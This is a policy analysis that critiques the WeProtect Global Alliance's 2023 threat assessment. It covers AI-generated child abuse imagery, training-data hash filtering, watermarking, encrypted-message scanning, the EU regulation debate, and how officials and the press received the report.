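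By the end of 2025 NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. An investigation that starts with a fake image can thus lead police to a child who needs protection, which complicates the assumption that synthetic images draw police away from real victims. Amazon, a source the Alliance had not anticipated, put a heavy load on the reporting system. Its million reports arrived without the files or their digital fingerprints, according to NCMEC's reply to Pfefferkorn, so they gave police nothing to act on.

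The prediction about the market has the weakest support. The Alliance wrote that viewing synthetic imagery adds to the demand for it, and that it might feed viewers' fantasies and lead some of them to offend more directly. It cited a British public inquiry and a psychological paper from 2021, before image generators came into wide use. The supply has spread since then. In 2025 the IWF found AI-generated CSAM on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media, and the adverts suggest someone expects to profit. But counts of images cannot show whether people who view them become more likely to abuse a child, or whether synthetic material replaces some of the demand for real photographs. Answering that would take research on offenders' behaviour over time.

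## The recommendations and how they were received

The Assessment makes three calls to action: invest in prevention, design the response around children's rights and views, and align laws across countries. Safety by Design is part of the first call. The WeProtect Global Alliance listed it as a separate fourth call in the press release, then went back to three in its annual review. The calls mention generative AI only as an example of a technology that needs Safety by Design. The measures specific to AI are three bullet points on page 22.

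### Prevention, children's views and aligned laws

The WeProtect Global Alliance takes its model of prevention from public health, which has three levels. Primary prevention is for everyone and includes relationship education and safer products. Secondary prevention is for people at risk of offending, who might call a helpline or enter therapy. Tertiary prevention tries to stop known offenders from offending again, mostly through courts, prisons and rehabilitation. The Alliance argues that most money now goes to the tertiary level and that most should go to the primary. It illustrates this with an inverted pyramid, whose proportions are only "indicative". In the notes, it cites an email from the psychologist Michael Seto and a UN teaching module.

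The case for intervening early is reasonable, because Canadian research found that men who committed a sex offence had often struggled with their urges for five to ten years beforehand, which leaves time for treatment. But the evidence that treatment prevents abuse is limited. Two of the Alliance's examples of successful secondary prevention concern partner violence among American veterans and suicide among bereaved children. School programmes improve children's knowledge and ability to protect themselves, but that doesn't show that they reduce abuse. The Alliance acknowledges that early treatment can conflict with another child protection policy, since laws that oblige therapists to report people who may be a danger can also deter those people from seeking help. Germany has no such law, which the Alliance gives as one reason for the success of Dunkelfeld, a confidential German treatment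 programme.

The second call is based largely on a poll of 650 children and adolescents aged 7 to 18. Most thought strangers were the most likely to harm them online, whereas in the Disrupting Harm study the child probably knew the offender in 60% of cases. The children also felt safest on private messaging apps, where the Alliance believes much of the harm happens. These results are a good reason to change what adults teach children. The Alliance also wants children to be able to hold companies to account, but does not explain in the call how they would do this.

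On legislation, the Alliance asks governments to ratify the Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty against child sexual abuse that countries outside Europe can also join. It also recommends rules based on principles rather than particular technologies. Its examples are a strange mixture that includes Ghana's policy on digital financial services and the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in October 2023.

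The main evidence for aligning laws comes from the Netherlands. After the Dutch government intervened, the country's share of known hosted CSAM fell from 77% in 2020 to 41% in 2022, while the American share rose from 5% to 15%. The Alliance sees this as displacement, but even if all the American increase came from the Netherlands, it would account for only 10 of the 36 percentage points the Dutch share lost. Shares also don't show whether the total amount of material rose or fell. The Alliance concedes that there is little evidence yet of how online safety laws affect abuse.

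The Alliance complained that many countries do not treat livestreamed abuse as a distinct crime. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a directive with new offences for livestreamed performances, grooming and manuals for abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

### Three measures for AI

The first measure, which came from the interview with Google, is to remove sexual content from training data by using hash lists of known CSAM. A developer computes a fingerprint for every image in a dataset, compares it with the list, and deletes and reports the matches. This keeps catalogued abuse images out of a new model and spares the children in them from having their images used again. The list covers only known abuse images, so it cannot remove sexual content in general, although the Alliance's wording implies that it can. Clean data also doesn't guarantee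 a safe model, because image generators can produce things unlike anything in their training data.

The need for the measure became clear two months later, in December 2023, when David Thiel of Stanford University reported 3,226 suspected abuse images among the links in LAION-5B. Developers had used LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images, to train Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of the suspected images, or about one for every five million links. The confirmed count is a minimum, because many links no longer worked and a hash list of known images misses new material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

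Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model or block requests, but once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can keep a copy. The Alliance knew that offenders were misusing openly released image generators, but none of its three measures deals with copies already in circulation.

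Amazon's many mistaken reports show that the hash-list measure also needs a rule for how close a match must be and a person to check the results, but the Alliance specified neither.

The second measure is a standard classification for synthetic imagery, so that police can sort and prioritise cases. The Alliance gives no source for it, though elsewhere it describes a shared classification scheme that INHOPE, a network of hotlines, launched in March 2023. Companies ticked NCMEC's "Generative AI" box for several unrelated reasons, and the resulting confusion supports the recommendation. A standard that separated generated files, attempted requests and old images in training data would have prevented much of that confusion. However, a classification only helps when someone can tell that an image is synthetic, and companies have rarely marked such files in their reports.

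Watermarking, the third measure, comes from the June 2023 paper by Thiel and colleagues. The developer builds a signal into each generated image, either in the attached data or in the pixels, and a detector later looks for it. This can quickly identify images made with a cooperating company's model. It works much less well with open models, because the developer cannot make other people keep the watermark, so an image without one may still be AI-generated. Even when an image has a watermark, police would still have to investigate whether a child was harmed, since the user may have started from a photograph of a real child.

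Seven large AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop watermarks or similar systems. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to mark synthetic output so that machines can recognise it.

### Was there "no evidence" of child safety in AI?

On page 41, the WeProtect Global Alliance writes that there is "currently no evidence" that developers have integrated child safety into the design and rollout of generative AI. The claim has no footnote and was wrong when the Alliance published it.

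In June 2022, OpenAI explained how it filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its image generator. Stability AI filtered explicit images from the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion in November 2022. In April 2023, OpenAI announced that it blocked uploads of CSAM to its image tools and reported them to NCMEC. According to the European Press Prize article, which appeared three weeks before the Assessment, OpenAI was also using Safer, Thorn's detection software. The Alliance quotes Thorn in the sentence just before its claim.

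The Assessment contains evidence against the claim. Page 49 describes workers in Kenya who labelled up to 250 passages of text per shift for ChatGPT. Their labels helped OpenAI build a filter for harmful text, including descriptions of child sexual abuse. The Alliance mentions them only as an example of poor working conditions.

Developers had published little evidence that their protections worked, and their practices varied widely, so a narrower claim to that effect would have been sound. The first version of Stable Diffusion was released with far weaker filtering than the second, and users could keep the earlier version. In early October 2023, Britain's data protection regulator warned Snap that it might have failed to assess the risks of its AI chatbot, which many teenagers used.

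### Commitments and laws since 2023

In April 2024 ten companies adopted Safety by Design principles that Thorn had drawn up with All Tech Is Human, an American non-profit. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as Stability AI and Mistral, which release models openly. The companies promised to remove CSAM from training data, test whether their models can produce it, and maintain the protections after release. These promises go further than the Alliance's three measures because they cover the whole life of a model, but they are voluntary.

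The Assessment probably had little influence on the principles. Thorn had published its own call for Safety by Design in generative AI earlier in 2023, and the Alliance cites that call.

Australia has gone furthest in making such duties compulsory. Its September 2023 measure was a code for search engines, covering their results and built-in AI functions, and it took effect in March 2024. The WeProtect Global Alliance's press release described the measure more broadly, as a "global first" requiring big technology companies to ensure that AI products cannot generate such imagery. Broader standards followed in December 2024. They apply to high-risk AI services and to websites that distribute models, one of the few points at which a regulator can reach open models.

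In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to ban possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to make CSAM, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban could apply to someone who shares an openly released model adapted for abuse, but it does not cover general-purpose models that people misuse.

In November 2025 the government added a provision that lets authorised companies and child protection bodies test whether a model can produce abuse images. Making such an image is a crime in Britain whatever the purpose, so developers who ran these tests had risked prosecution. Some of the evidence that the Alliance complained was missing would therefore have been illegal to gather.

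### Detecting abuse in encrypted messages

The most contested passage of the Assessment is about end-to-end encryption. The Alliance accepts that encryption protects children as well as adults, including young people whose sexuality puts them in danger under an oppressive government, but warns that it also hides abuse from companies and police. The Alliance asserts that companies can detect abuse in encrypted services without loss of privacy or security, and lists three ways to do so.

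In client-side scanning, software on the phone checks each image against a list of known abuse images before the message is encrypted, and a match can trigger a report. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer perform calculations on data without decrypting it. A secure enclave on a server decrypts the message, checks it and passes it on.

The secure enclave conflicts with the Alliance's own definition of end-to-end encryption, because someone other than the sender and recipient decrypts the message. Homomorphic encryption keeps the content hidden during the calculation, but the system can only report abuse if someone learns the result, which would tell the provider something about the message that the encryption was supposed to hide.

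The sources in the notes do not support the Alliance either. The Alliance cites an article in The Verge about Apple's decision to drop a scanning plan as its source for the statement that detection is technically possible. Its source for client-side scanning is an Internet Society fact sheet whose title includes the claim that the technique "Threatens Trustworthy, Private Communications".

Cryptographers have several objections, many of which appear in the European Press Prize article. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University argued that interfering with encryption creates weaknesses that criminals could exploit, including people looking for images of children. Ana-Maria Cretu and Shubham Jain of Imperial College London showed that someone could secretly adapt a scanning system to recognise faces. Ross Anderson of Cambridge University expected governments to extend scanning to terrorism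 and then to other crimes. This had some basis, since Europol told the Commission at a July 2022 meeting that other areas of crime "would benefit from detection" too. A Commission official replied that Europol should be realistic, given the sensitivities.

Detection software also makes errors, especially when it looks for new material. Suppose people send a billion images a day through a service, and 10,000 of them show abuse. A classifier that catches all 10,000 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent images would raise about a million false alarms a day, and 99% of its alerts would be wrong. Matching images against a hash list produces far fewer errors.

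Supporters of scanning have answered some of these objections. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical experts at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations if designers added the right safeguards. Apple's plan to scan photos that users uploaded to its cloud storage included some safeguards. An image would have counted only if child protection groups in at least two countries had listed it, and Apple's staff would have looked at an account only after about 30 matches. These rules would have made false alarms rare and secret additions to the list difficult, but they would not have stopped a government from ordering Apple to change them. In 2023, Apple concluded that scanning would endanger users' privacy and security.

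The Alliance also cites a European poll in which 83% of respondents supported detecting abuse in encrypted messages. The poll is evidence about whether such a law would be popular, but not about whether the technology is safe.

A more promising answer appears on page 37 of the Assessment, which describes Apple's warnings about nudity on children's phones and Salus, an app that blocks abuse images on the devices of volunteers who fear they might view them. Neither needs to break encryption or reveal a message's contents to anyone else. However, they protect only people who have them switched on, and a determined offender will not switch them on.

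The Alliance was wrong to present the matter as settled. Some forms of on-device detection are compatible with private messaging, but scanning that reports users to the authorities takes away some of their privacy. The dispute is over whether the benefit to children justifies that loss.

### The EU proposal

This dispute has held up the European Commission's proposed regulation since May 2022. In November 2023, the month after the Assessment came out, the European Parliament adopted a position that limited scanning orders to suspects and exempted end-to-end encrypted messages. Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that by June 2026 the member states wanted to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted compulsory scanning of suspects only.

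Companies depended on a temporary exemption from EU privacy law to scan private messages. The exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and Thorn (2026) joined more than 240 organisations in condemning the gap. In July lawmakers allowed scanning again until 2028, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

A sixth round of negotiations on the permanent law, on 29 September 2026, also failed to settle the question of private chats, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, welcomed the outcome in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) and credited civil society pressure and Parliament's firmness with preventing a "dirty deal".

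### Officials and companies

The press release for the Assessment contains more than 20 endorsements. Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner behind the proposal, used hers to campaign for it, writing that "The European Union urgently needs to adopt my proposal". She was not independent of the Alliance. Her department had granted it almost €1 million for a summit and for work with police, according to the European Press Prize article. Antonio Labrador Jimenez, an official who helped draft the proposal, had sat on the Alliance's board since 2020. In July 2022 he briefed the board on the proposal, and the board discussed a media strategy for it.

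Several other endorsements came from insiders. The speakers from UNICEF, INTERPOL, Snap, the Australian regulator and the UAE's interior ministry were all on the Alliance's board. Albert Antwi-Boasiako, who runs Ghana's Cyber Security Authority and called the series "an essential tool", had served on the steering committee. His agency also reported the main findings in its *WeProtect GLOBAL ALLIANCE'S GLOBAL THREAT ASSESSMENT 2023*.

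Some officials made claims about AI that went beyond the evidence. Henri Verdier, France's digital ambassador, described a new form of abuse as "financial extortion through the use of generative AI". The Alliance lists AI-written extortion messages as one possible misuse, but it does not attribute the rise in financial sextortion to AI. Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi of the UAE's interior ministry named AI as a main driver of the increase in abuse, although the 87% rise in reports came before the AI cases began.

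In the release, TikTok, Meta, Microsoft and Snap praised the report or its aims but promised nothing new. Meta pointed out that it reports more CSAM to NCMEC than any other service. The Alliance had compared the industry's spending on child safety unfavourably with Meta's 2022 profit, which it put at $43 billion, but Meta's published results show a net income of about $23.2 billion.

The Alliance took its findings to two international meetings that autumn. It ran a workshop on them before the Paris Peace Forum, ahead of a child protection meeting that Verdier hosted. Shailey Hingorani, one of the Assessment's three authors, spoke about AI-generated imagery at a British government event before the AI Safety Summit, and the Alliance signed a joint statement on the subject, according to the NWG Network. This shows that the Alliance had access to policymakers, but not that the Assessment changed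 their decisions. The Alliance also reports that regulators around the world were particularly interested in Crisp's figures on grooming times, but it does not name any of them.

### Press and critics

The Alliance claims that the Assessment reached more than 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. The Alliance does not explain the figure, which is probably the combined potential audience of every outlet that mentioned the report.

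Much of the coverage reprinted the WeProtect Global Alliance's press release. Nigeria's Guardian printed the text, and ThePrint in India carried a version labelled as a press release. Daily News Egypt ran the same wording under its own name as a news story, *87% increase in child sexual abuse online*.

The National, a newspaper in the UAE, did add reporting. Webster (2023), in *Online gaming poses alarming threat to children's safety, report finds*, covered the findings alongside Australia's search engine rules, China's security requirements for AI services and American calls for watermarks. But the article also introduced mistakes. It said children faced high-risk grooming within 19 seconds of going online, but Crisp had measured the 19 seconds from an offender's first message. Like Verdier, it conflated extortion with generative AI. It also attributed the rise in reports to the popularity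 of online gaming, which the Alliance had not done.

Critics paid more attention to the campaign for the EU law than to the Assessment. In the same month, ARTICLE 19 objected in *Concerns that Commission is giving privileged access to AI industry* (2023) to the Commission's dealings with companies and to adverts for the proposal, which Johansson's department had allegedly aimed at selected users of X. Giacomo Zandonini, one of the reporters who had investigated the campaign, told IJ4EU that Johansson's office tried to play down their findings.

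Some of the criticism came from within child protection. The German Child Protection Association called reliance on purely technical solutions "a fatal mistake", according to the European Press Prize article. Arda Gerkens, who ran the Dutch hotline Offlimits until September 2023, complained that Johansson had visited Silicon Valley but never accepted an invitation to the hotline. Gerkens thought the commissioner listened too much to "companies pretending to be NGOs", and named Thorn as an example.
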